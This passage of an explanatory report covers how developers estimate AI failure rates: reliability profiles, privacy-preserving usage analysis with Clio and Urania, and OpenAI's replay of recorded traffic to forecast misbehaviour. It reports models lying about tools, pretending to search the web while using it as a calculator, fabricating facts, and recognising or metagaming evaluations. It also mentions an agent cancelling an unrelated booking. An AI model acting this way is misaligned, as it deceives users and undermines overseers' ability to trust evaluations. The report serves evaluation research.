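
| Consideration | Question for the billing assistant |
|---|---|
| Claim | What failure rate is acceptable, and with what confidence? |
| Unit | When does one billing dispute begin and end? |
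| Failure and severity | Does awkward wording count, or only wrong advice? |
| Oracle | Who judges the answers, and how often are they mistaken? |
| Failure process | Are the results passes and failures, grades, or counts over time? |
| Dependence | Which conversations share a customer or an outage? |
| Operational profile | How often does each kind of dispute occur? |
| Variation within a demand | In how many ways do customers describe the same dispute? |
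| Uncertainty | Which sources of error does the interval include? |
| Lifetime | Which changes require a new assessment? |

In his example, the company will accept the assistant only if the 95% upper limit on serious failures is below 2.5% of conversations. The estimate of 1.8% is below 2.5%, but the upper limit is 2.9%, so the evidence is insufficient. With 25 failures in 1,400 independent conversations, also about 1.8%, the upper limit would be just under 2.5%.

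Zhao turns the ten considerations into six lines of research: specifying the claim, learning and updating the profile, measuring the oracle's errors, modeling variation within demands, modeling dependence, and combining the results into an estimate with rules for reassessment. He proposes checking each part against later use. For example, a profile should help predict failures in data that the researchers did not use to build it.

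Some of the parts have long histories in software engineering, but Zhao acknowledges that nobody has validated the programme as a whole. The billing figures are invented. It is also unclear whether a company could collect enough data to estimate all the parts at once. If a rare group of customers has few conversations and the judges share a bias, quite different failure rates may fit the same records. Zhao would then have the company report a cautious limit or say that the evidence does not support the claim.

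He leaves a full treatment of agents to further research. The unit of use for an agent might be a complete mission, with a profile that covers the state of the environment, the available tools and the chance that a person intervenes. The oracle would also have to check what the agent did along the way, because a test that checks only the ticket would pass an agent that books the right flight but cancels an unrelated hotel reservation.

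## Estimating the usage distribution from deployment traffic

Musa's engineers had to build their profiles from business cases and expert guesses. A company that runs a chatbot can use its own records of what people did with it. But no team can read millions of messages a day, and many messages contain things users would not want a stranger to see. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, handles both problems. A language model reads the conversations, and analysts see only descriptions of large groups.

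### How Clio sorts conversations

1. Analysts draw a random sample of conversations, such as one million from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot.

2. Clio extracts *facets* from each conversation, which are attributes such as the language, the number of turns and the task. A program counts the turns, while a model describes the task in a short phrase.

3. Clio converts the task descriptions into embeddings and groups them with an algorithm called *k-means*. The algorithm starts with a chosen number of centres and assigns each conversation to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its group and repeats the process until the groups settle.

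4. A model reads some of the conversations in each group and writes a title and a summary.

5. Clio combines the groups, of which there may be thousands, into broader ones, with a few dozen at the top level.

6. Analysts explore the result as a map or a tree. They can rank the groups by size, growth, the share of requests that the model refused or the scores from a safety classifier.

The cost is low, at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations.

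Clio protects privacy in four ways. The model that describes each conversation is instructed to leave out private information. Clio then discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts, so one person with thousands of similar conversations can't form a group alone. The model that summarises the groups is also instructed to leave out private information. Finally, another model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly, to include anything that identifies a village of 100 people or a business with 15 employees.

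### Testing Clio's accuracy and privacy

Nobody knows the true distribution of topics on Claude.ai, so Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on artificial conversations. They divided a list of broad categories into narrower ones and generated 19,476 transcripts in several languages to fit them. Clio then formed its own narrow groups from the transcripts and assigned them to the broad categories. It reproduced the original categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing.

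This is good evidence that Clio can recover broad topics. Real conversations are harder to sort, though, because a user might go from a tax question to a birthday poem, while each artificial conversation was written to fit a single category. Tamkin and colleagues expect the grouping to work less well for conversations that span categories and for rare topics. The 94% is also for the broad categories, so we can't tell from it how well Clio would measure the share of one narrow group.

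Tamkin and colleagues audited Clio's privacy by running it on 5,000 real Claude.ai conversations and scoring the text at each stage for private information, on a scale from 1 to 5. The amount of private information fell at each stage, and the audit found none in the final group summaries. But 5,000 conversations produce far fewer groups. If the groups had averaged 50 conversations, there would have been 100 groups, and finding no private information in 100 groups is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. The safeguards may also fail together, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. Three of the four rely on a language model's judgement, so a detail that the first model doesn't recognise as private may get past the others too.

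### What a formal guarantee adds and costs

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, object that Clio's privacy depends on how well a particular model follows instructions, which may change with the next version. Their system, developed at Google, has a mathematical guarantee called *differential privacy*. Take two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any such pair and any set of possible results $S$,

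$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 0, including a conversation can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. Someone who sees the result therefore can't be confident whether that conversation was in the data. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from systems like Clio, explains that this limit also prevents an attacker from reliably recovering what the conversation contained.

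Urania begins like Clio, by summarising conversations and converting the summaries into embeddings. A private version of k-means then produces slightly inaccurate centres, and Urania assigns each conversation to the group with the nearest centre. It adds random noise to the size of each group and skips groups whose noisy size is below a threshold. For the remaining groups, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200 for each sampled conversation. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise again and keeps the most frequent ones. Another model writes the group's summary from those keywords alone, so it can't reveal a conversation, however badly it follows instructions.

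Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They compared it with a simplified version of Clio, because Anthropic had not published Clio's code. The table shows how many of the simplified Clio's topics also appeared in Urania's summaries. The second column gives the total $\varepsilon$ across the separate parts of the procedure.

| Privacy setting | Total ε | Share of topics covered | Approximate number of groups |
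|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | Unlimited | 91% | Not given |
| Very low | 17 | 72% | 3,700 |
| Low | 14 | 46% | 3,300 |
| Medium | 8 | 27% | Not given |
| High | 5 | 8% | 300 |

With an $\varepsilon$ of 5, one conversation could make a result up to 148 times as likely. With an $\varepsilon$ of 17, the factor could be as high as 24 million, which is hardly a guarantee, though the actual leakage may be far smaller than this limit.

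A language model compared the two systems' summaries and preferred Urania's in 62% to 70% of comparisons, perhaps because they were shorter and more focused. This doesn't show that Urania's summaries were good, since both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when the model graded their summaries separately.

The loss of topics is more serious for a safety estimate. Between the very low and low settings, the number of groups falls by 11% but topic coverage falls by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private version of k-means systematically drops certain types of conversation, but their evaluation can't show which ones. They list preserving minority topics as future work.

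Most of the loss of accuracy comes from discovering the groups rather than counting them. In these tests, the noise added to a group's size has a standard deviation of about 1.4 conversations, which is negligible for a group of 150. A developer that already has a list of usage classes could skip the discovery step and publish noisy counts close to the true ones.

*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) describes how Google has since used Urania to study image generation and editing, where the company restricts access to user data especially tightly. *SHIP* (2026) compares Urania with four other methods that offer strict guarantees, and notes that earlier work mostly released each attribute separately. An analyst would learn how many conversations were in Swahili and how many were about medicine, but not how many were both. Multiplying the two shares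 to estimate the overlap could mislead, as it could in the telephone billing profile.

### What the usage studies measured

In Clio's random sample of one million Claude.ai conversations, web and mobile app development was the largest category, at just over 10%. Various kinds of writing, research and education each accounted for 6% to 10%. The sample came from the Free and Pro plans and left out business customers.

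Anthropic has since expanded this work into its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic counted over 3,000 different work tasks on Claude.ai, and the ten most common made up 24% of the sampled conversations. Just over half of Claude.ai conversations were collaborative, with the user learning, getting feedback or improving a draft over several turns. Traffic through the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model, was mostly automated. In the previous edition, Anthropic reported that coding and office work made up a larger share of API use than of Claude.ai use. The March edition covered one week in February 2026, and according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, its sample contained one million conversations from Claude.ai and the API.

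In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations continuously instead of for a week at a time, and added two products for longer tasks, Claude Code for programming and Cowork for other work. A classifier labeled 93% of conversations in chat and Cowork as producing a definite output. The most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%), while code and technical work together made up about a sixth.

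EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports on a newer study of scientific research, from November 2026, that covered 207,049 sessions. Researchers used 33.7% of their Claude sessions, and 48.1% of their Claude Code sessions, for data analysis.

People outside the companies can read complete conversations in two public collections. WildChat contains about a million conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, gathered by offering free access to the models on the website Hugging Face. OpenAI also uses it as a source of test prompts. LMSYS-Chat-1M is about as large and comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models.

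| Sample | Size and period | Whose use it covers | Whose use it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clio study | 1 million conversations, published in 2024 | Free and Pro users of Claude.ai | Team, Enterprise and API customers |
| Economic Index, January 2026 | 13 to 20 November 2025 | Free and Pro users of Claude.ai; direct API customers | Team and Enterprise plans; API customers who go through another company |
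| Economic Index, March 2026 | 1 million conversations, 5 to 12 February 2026 | Claude.ai users; direct API customers | API customers who go through another company |
| Economic Index, June 2026 | Continuous sample that includes April and May 2026 | Users of chat, Cowork and Claude Code; direct API customers | API customers who go through another company |
| WildChat | About 1 million conversations | People who took up an offer of free access | People who use ChatGPT directly |
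| LMSYS-Chat-1M | About 1 million conversations | Visitors to a site for comparing models | People who use a single chatbot for everyday tasks |

The estimated usage distribution depends on which conversations are sampled. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on the public collections, coding made up 15% to 25% of conversations in each. But WildChat contained many requests to write prompts for image generators, and LMSYS-Chat-1M had more conversations in which people deliberately tested the model's abilities and limits, as might be expected of people who seek out a free demonstration or a comparison site. A developer that used either collection as its operational profile would overestimate how often ordinary users try to break the model.

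### Errors that a larger sample does not remove

In a sample of a million conversations, sampling error is small for common classes. If a class has a 1% share and the draws are independent, the 95% interval runs from 0.98% to 1.02%. For a class that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, the sample would contain about ten examples, and the interval would run from roughly half the estimate to almost twice it.

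However, conversations from the same source are not independent. Clio uncovered a network of automated accounts that used Claude to generate search-engine spam on a single topic. Ten thousand conversations from such a network come from one person running a script, and they disappear from the traffic as soon as the developer bans the accounts.

The timing of the sample can also bias it. Personal use makes up about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, so a sample from a single Tuesday would underestimate personal use over the whole week, even if it contained a million conversations.

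Leaving out a population can cause much larger errors. Suppose 60% of a model's traffic comes from a chatbot, where one conversation in 1,000 goes badly wrong, and 40% comes from API customers' agents, where one in 100 does. The overall failure rate is 0.6 × 0.001 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.46%. A study of the chatbot alone would estimate 0.1%, and sampling ten times as many chats wouldn't correct the error. The developer also needs to know the 60/40 split to combine separate failure rates for the chatbot and the API.

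Errors in classification matter most for small classes. Say that a class makes up 0.5% of use. The classifier catches 94% of its conversations but also wrongly includes 0.5% of all the others. It will report a share of 0.005 × 0.94 + 0.995 × 0.005, or about 0.97%, nearly twice the true figure. If people check enough labels to measure both kinds of error, the developer can correct the share:

$$\hat p = \frac{q-b}{a-b}$$

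Here $q$ is the reported share, $a$ is the fraction of the class the classifier catches, and $b$ is the fraction of other conversations it wrongly includes. With the figures above, the formula gives back 0.5%. But if $b$ were really 0.9%, the same reported share would mean the class makes up only 0.07% of use. The developer therefore has to measure $b$ very precisely, which means checking thousands of conversations outside the class.

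Classifiers disagree in the areas that matter for safety. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model score conversations for how concerning they were, then compared the average score in each group with the share that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation was fairly high, at 0.71, but the two measures could still differ widely in particular groups. The safety classifiers often flagged harmless job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. In a group about fictional roleplay without limits, they flagged 31% of conversations. Tamkin and colleagues call these cases errors, which assumes that the model's scores are correct, but the model can make mistakes too.

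The classes in the usage studies are also too broad to predict misbehaviour. The June Economic Index, for example, treats blog posts as one category of output, but the median chat or Cowork conversation that produces one has 13 rounds of exchange, while the median Claude Code session has a single human prompt. A user in a 13-round conversation can object to an invented quotation partway through, whereas with a single prompt the model may finish and save the post before anybody reads it. Across all outputs, Anthropic rates Claude Code sessions an average of 0.37 points more autonomous on a five-point scale, and attributes about two-thirds of the difference to users delegating more of the same kinds of task.

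The published data describe some of these conditions, but only a few at a time. Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026) for the January edition lists each task's share of use and breaks each task down by one other attribute, such as the type of collaboration or the estimated autonomy. An outsider can't find out how often users fully delegate a given task in Portuguese, let alone with permission to delete files. The data do include an automatic judgement of whether each conversation succeeded, so anyone can estimate a rough failure rate for Claude.ai by weighting each task's failure rate by its share of use. This estimate would cover unfinished or unsuccessful work, but not cases where the model completes the work and lies about how it did so.

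The usage studies come closest to what Musa calls a functional profile. They help a developer find gaps in a test set, such as a lack of document writing tasks. But to estimate how often a model misbehaves, the developer needs whole demands, including their conditions, and has to get those from the conversations themselves.

### How a minimum group size hides rare failures

Suppose an analyst sorts a million conversations into groups and publishes only the groups with at least 200 conversations. Of the million, 999,500 are ordinary, and the model behaves dangerously in one of every 100,000 of these. The other 500 fall into five unusual groups of 100 each, such as requests for help stopping a particular medicine abruptly, and the model gives dangerous advice in one of every five of these.

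| Conversations | Number | Failure rate | Expected failures | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary groups | 999,500 | 0.001% | 10 | Yes |
| Five rare groups | 500 | 20% | 100 | No |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.011% | 110 | |

Estimating the failure rate from the published groups gives 10 per million instead of 110. The minimum removes only 0.05% of the conversations, but these contain 91% of the failures.

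If the analyst also publishes the number of discarded conversations, readers can calculate an upper limit. In the worst case, all 500 missing conversations failed, so the total is at most about 510 per million. Anthropic's public data have a single category for conversations that the company filtered for privacy or couldn't classify, so readers can't tell how much of it consists of rare subjects and how much of vague requests.

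The analyst can reduce the problem by merging the five groups into one called "stopping a medicine abruptly", which has 500 conversations and passes the minimum. This works if somebody knew in advance that these conversations belonged together. A larger sample also helps, because in ten million conversations each of the five groups would have about 1,000 and could appear separately. Neither remedy helps if k-means has put the rare conversations in a large group about general health, whose summary describes the common themes and would probably not mention them.

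Clio's designers acknowledge that it is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and can't prove that a pattern is absent. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace a group back to individual accounts. Anthropic can therefore use Clio to see rare conversations that others can't.

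### Who can estimate the profile

The developer has the best view of the traffic, but it is incomplete. Anthropic excludes certain customers from safety analyses, including trusted organisations whose agreements forbid it to keep their data. These customers may use the model quite differently from the public. If a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run it on their own computers, and nobody has a record of most of that use.

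A company that builds a product on somebody else's model can often estimate that product's profile better than the model's developer can. The operator of Zhao's billing assistant, for example, knows which system prompt it wrote, which tools it connected and whether the customer phoned to complain afterwards. However, its profile applies only to billing questions.

Researchers can also work inside a provider under restrictions. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) studied how people's use of Bing Copilot changes over time. Automatic filters first removed phone numbers, email addresses and similar details from the conversations. Language models then classified the text on secure servers, and the researchers analyzed files containing only the classifications and simple measurements. Every published figure covers more than 200 users. Microsoft Research's own ethics and privacy reviewers approved the study.

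An independent auditor could use the same arrangement, but it should define the classes and failures itself and be able to confirm that the sample is random and includes the API traffic. If the developer chooses the classes and draws the sample, the auditor can check the arithmetic but cannot tell whether the choice of classes obscures a problem.

Other outside researchers can use WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and any aggregate statistics that companies release. Anthropic's public dataset *EconomicIndex* (2025) includes figures for individual groups of conversations. Researchers can replay the conversations in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M on a new model, which they can't do with aggregate statistics.

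The main argument for wider access is that the developer chooses the sample, the classes and the grader, and a low failure rate helps it sell the product. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that companies face competitive pressure to keep usage data private even when publishing it would be in the public interest. They published Claude's most common uses despite the possible commercial harm, but no one can rely on every company to do the same.

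The main objection is the risk to users. Conversations can identify people even without names, and a group summary can expose a small community without identifying any member. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that someone could misuse a tool like Clio in ways that violate civil liberties, and the civil society experts they consulted asked about government access to the data. These are strong reasons not to share transcripts, but much weaker reasons not to let an auditor supply its own list of classes and receive noisy counts.

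The loss of accuracy would be modest. When each conversation belongs to exactly one class, a developer can publish all the counts with $\varepsilon = 1$ by adding noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 to each count. Like Urania's guarantee, this protects single conversations, but many people have dozens. To protect everything a user wrote, the developer could include at most 20 conversations per person and add 20 times as much noise, for a standard deviation of about 28. The counts would then underrepresent the heaviest users.

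With that much noise, a class of 100 conversations in a million would usually have a reported count between about 45 and 155. The auditor would know that the class exists and roughly how common it is, whereas a minimum count of 200 would have removed it. Classification error would then be a bigger problem than the noise. If the classifier wrongly includes one in 10,000 of the other conversations, it adds another 100 to the count, so people would have to read some of the conversations in that class after all.

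## Replaying recorded traffic through an unreleased model

A developer that has recorded its own traffic can pick conversations at random, have the new model answer them and count the bad answers. It doesn't need to sort the traffic into classes and count how often each occurs. OpenAI calls this *deployment simulation*, and in June 2026 it published tests of the method on its GPT-5 series.

### From a recorded message to a forecast

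Williams and colleagues divide the method into five steps. Below, Y is the model people already use and X is the candidate to replace it.

1. OpenAI draws user messages from recent conversations with Y, each with equal probability. For each message it keeps the conversation prefix and deletes everything after it.

2. X writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the real service.

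3. An automated audit searches X's replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.

4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and fix the instructions for a grader for each kind. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.

5. After the release, the same graders label a sample of X's real traffic. The researchers check whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction and how close the forecast came.

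The forecast estimates a familiar sum:

$$r(X \to Y) = \sum_h P_Y(h)\,f_X(h)$$

Here $P_Y(h)$ is the probability that a random message in Y's traffic comes with prefix $h$, and $f_X(h)$ is the probability that X's reply to $h$ shows the misbehaviour. The notation $X \to Y$ means that X replies to prefixes from Y's traffic. The sum is a probability of failure on demand, where each reply is one demand.

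OpenAI doesn't have to work out $P_Y(h)$, because a random draw from the log already selects each prefix with that probability. Replaying prefixes also doesn't require the list of operations that Musa's engineers needed, or the states and transition probabilities that Whittaker and Thomason needed. Each prefix keeps the user's language, wording and earlier messages in the combination in which they occurred.

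However, OpenAI wants to know X's rate in X's own traffic, $\sum_h P_X(h)\,f_X(h)$. The forecast matches this rate only if people write to X much as they wrote to the old model and X behaves in the replay as it would in the real service.

### The conversations behind the tests

| Model | Dates of the conversations | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | 200,000 |
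| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | 700,000 |

These are all "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The 1.3 million conversations come from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding product Codex. For technical reasons they also left out every conversation with an attached file, so the sample has no conversations in which a user uploads a laboratory report and asks what it means. The results therefore apply to ordinary chat by private users, but not to most work by agents.

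The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as harassment or unsafe advice about self-harm. The other nine include inventing tool results, claiming to be working in the background and saying in the reasoning that the conversation is a test. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in each conversation.

The GPT-5.4 study was a forecast in the ordinary sense, while the studies of earlier models were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its predictions on 6 March 2026, improved the replay pipeline after the release, and registered new predictions on 20 April. The team did not look at the outcomes until the next day.

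Williams and colleagues compare the method with two simpler ones. The first uses OpenAI's existing tests on hard prompts, which cover only nine of the categories. The second assumes that each rate will be the same as it was for the previous model.

### Predicting which way a rate will move

For the nine categories with hard prompts, three changes of model give 27 comparisons.

| Real change in the rate | Comparisons | Replay predicted the direction | Hard prompts predicted the direction |
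|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 | 9 |

The first row shows the main result, which is the one The Decoder reported. Across all 20 categories, replay correctly predicted 84% of changes by a factor of 1.5 or more. Neither method did much better than chance on small changes, but these matter less because a developer can usually tolerate them.

Much of replay's lead in the first row comes from one category, extremist content. Three of the hard prompts' six misses are in this category, where every model scored zero failures and the tests therefore predicted no change. Replay got all three right, but on very little evidence. Its forecasts for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were 0.7 and 1.3 per 100,000 replies, about what one and two flagged replies in 200,000 would give. Without extremist content, replay gets nine out of ten cases right and hard prompts get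 seven, so the methods differ on just two cases.

Sorting the comparisons by how much the rate really changed also has a problem, since nobody knows that before the release. A developer needs to know how far to trust a large *predicted* change. According to the published figures, replay predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 comparisons. It got the direction right in ten of those 12, and in seven the real change was also at least that large. That is a respectable record, though the other five of the 12 predictions would have been exaggerated or wrong.

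### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

Replay also predicts the rates themselves. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the GPT-5 series. A forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000 when the true rate is 10. Across 60 pairs of category and model, the correlation between the logarithms of the forecast and real rates was 0.91. Some of that correlation is easy to achieve, because models invent facts far more often than they praise extremists, and a forecast that got only this difference right would already correlate well.

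The GPT-5.4 results include some very good forecasts and some very bad ones. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for six of the 20 categories.

| Category | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Confirmation hacking (needless requests for confirmation) | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
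| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, which is the method's best result, lying about tools became three times as common and replay predicted the new rate to within 5%. The last row shows the worst error, for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. Replay predicted that this would almost disappear, but it became three times as common. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while repeating the GPT-5.2 rate would have been too low by a factor of three.

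Over all 20 categories, replay came closer than the unchanged rates in 11. The median error works out at about 1.5 times for both. For the formal comparison, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast $p$ by

$$-\frac{1}{N}\big[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\big]$$

where $K$ is the number of flagged replies among the $N$ in the sample. A lower score means that the forecast made the real outcome less surprising. Frequent misbehaviours affect this score most. Replay lost heavily on fabricated facts, won almost exactly as much back on lying about tools, and lost again on calculator hacking. The other 17 categories nearly cancel out.

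On average, replay scored slightly worse than the unchanged rates. The test of the difference gave p = 0.66, meaning that if the methods were equally good and chance decided which one each category favoured, a result at least this favourable to replay would occur about two times in three. The result therefore did not support the study's main hypothesis.

The secondary hypothesis was that replay would predict rates better than the hard prompts. To turn a test score on the hard prompts into a rate, the researchers fitted a line for each category to the results of the three earlier models. Three points are very few for fitting a line, and one estimate was far too low. GPT-5.4 failed none of the hard prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4.

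| Forecasts and data | Against unchanged rates | Against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered 6 March, before the release | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | Better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| Registered 20 April, before seeing outcomes | Better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | Better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| After correcting errors | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | Better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The team made both corrections after seeing the outcomes. One fixed a mistake in the hard-prompt estimates, and the other changed a mistyped GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts from 74 to 267.7. Both made replay look worse, which is evidence of the team's honesty. Williams and colleagues nevertheless say that the final p = 0.047 does not count as confirmation. The forecasts made before the release did not convincingly beat either rival.

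Replay adds something to last month's rates because it can warn of a change, which an assumption of no change never can. It came closer to the new rate than last month's rate did in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine steadier ones. A developer could reasonably start from the old rate and use replay to look for departures from it, provided the developer knows how often replay raises a false alarm.

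### An unfaithful replay and changed prompts

A forecast can be wrong because X behaves differently in the replay than in the real service, or because users send X different prompts from the ones they sent Y. Williams and colleagues separate the two by having GPT-5.4 also answer prefixes from its own traffic:

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

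The left side is the forecast divided by the real rate. In the first factor on the right, the model and the replay environment are the same and only the prompts differ. In the second, the prompts come from the same traffic and only the environment differs. Errors in the two factors can cancel. If the new prompts halve the failure rate and the replay misses half of the failures, the forecast will equal the real rate despite both errors.

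For GPT-5.4, changed prompts explain little of the largest errors. With a perfectly faithful replay, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of eight or more. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the replay used a different sampling pipeline from the one that serves ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed this. Calculator hacking was plausibly affected most because it consists of misusing a tool, and the replay has to supply that tool.

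OpenAI regards this as good news because engineers can repair an environment more easily than they can foresee what users will ask.

The finding comes from one pair of similar models, released a few months apart to largely the same users. Prompts changed little between those releases in the ways that matter here, but they might change much more after a release that lets people do new things.

A developer can measure the replay environment's error before a release by replaying the current model on its own traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) does this for GPT-5.5 and reports that the estimates were off by a median factor of 1.2. The larger errors were mostly in rare categories, where chance could explain them. To predict the effect of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models, OpenAI then replayed both Sol and GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5 traffic and compared the results. If the replay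 misses 30% of failures for both models, the ratio of their failure rates will still be right, but it will be wrong if the replay distorts one model's rate more than the other's.

The comparison predicted about the same amount of disallowed content overall. Sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses on mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories, so with ten categories, one significant result could easily be due to chance.

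### Misbehaviour that nobody had listed

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. It was the only significant new misalignment that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT traffic from these releases, and they report that their audit of replayed conversations would have found it before the release. Because they already knew about it and it was fairly common, this result is weak evidence that the audit would find the next new misalignment.

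For GPT-5.4, an audit of real traffic found no new types of misbehaviour. To turn this into an upper limit, the researchers assumed that the audit recognises any new type that appears at least ten times in the sample. At a rate of 2.86 per 100,000, a type would appear 20 times on average in 700,000 replies, and the chance of fewer than ten appearances is 0.5%. Allowing for up to ten new types brings the total risk of missing one to 5%. The arithmetic is sound, but the limit depends on the assumption about the audit, which is supported by only one retrospective success.

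OpenAI does not expect replay to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million messages has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays, so the researchers also recommend fault-seeking tests and uneven sampling.

### Whether the model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) say in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, made the same point about OpenAI's later model GPT-6 Astra, according to the outlet Transformer. Apollo said Astra recognised tests so often that its low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment.

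Williams and colleagues measured recognition in three ways, all with GPT-5.2. A detector, a separate copy of the model, classified each finished transcript by whether it came from a test. One monitor looked for statements in the reasoning that somebody was testing the model's alignment. Another looked for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how graders or overseers will respond.

| Source of the transcripts | Detector calls it a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
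|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Four capability tests | 98.9% to 100% | 0% | 0.84% to 29.06% |

Replayed traffic is much closer to real traffic than to any conventional test. The detector mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Its mistakes on real traffic largely involved people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

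The rates differed widely between the pooled tests. The model never mentioned an alignment test in eight of the 15 scheming datasets, but it mentioned one 44% of the time in a large dataset about sabotaging safety evaluations. That dataset accounts for nearly all of the 26.80%.

Replay produced fewer mentions of testing than real use did. A commenter in a forum discussion of the paper by Williams and colleagues attributes this to tools. On this account, errors and unexpectedly changed files make a model more likely to mention testing, and the simpler replay may contain fewer of them. If so, replay could also miss failures that these events cause.

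The experiment also used the easiest case, in which GPT-5.2 continued conversations it had written. In a real forecast, the candidate continues another model's replies and might detect that they differ from its own. These figures don't measure how often that happens.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task to read files, run programs or send network requests. By the time the task is replayed, the files and services will have changed. An unreleased model acting on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

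Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model invent the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, chosen at random from those with a complete record of the code. The simulating model had four aids:

- The original run, so that an identical call could get an identical result and an old network failure could happen again.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run harmless commands for real.
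- A searchable collection of calls and responses from other tasks.
- Read-only access to network services.

In a test of realism, a judge based on GPT-5.4 saw a real and a simulated continuation in random order and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time with none of the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, where 50% would be pure guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, its misbehaviour rates were also roughly within the margin of error of the real ones. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

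This is an impressive improvement, but a poor judge might also fail to tell the two runs apart. GPT-5.4 was both the judge and the simulator, so the judge may share the simulator's blind spots. The researchers tried to counter this by alternately improving the simulator and the judge over eight rounds. A harder problem is that the original run helps the simulator less when the new model takes a different path, and new kinds of failure are likely to occur on such paths.

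OpenAI has continued to use the method for agents. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Replaying public conversations

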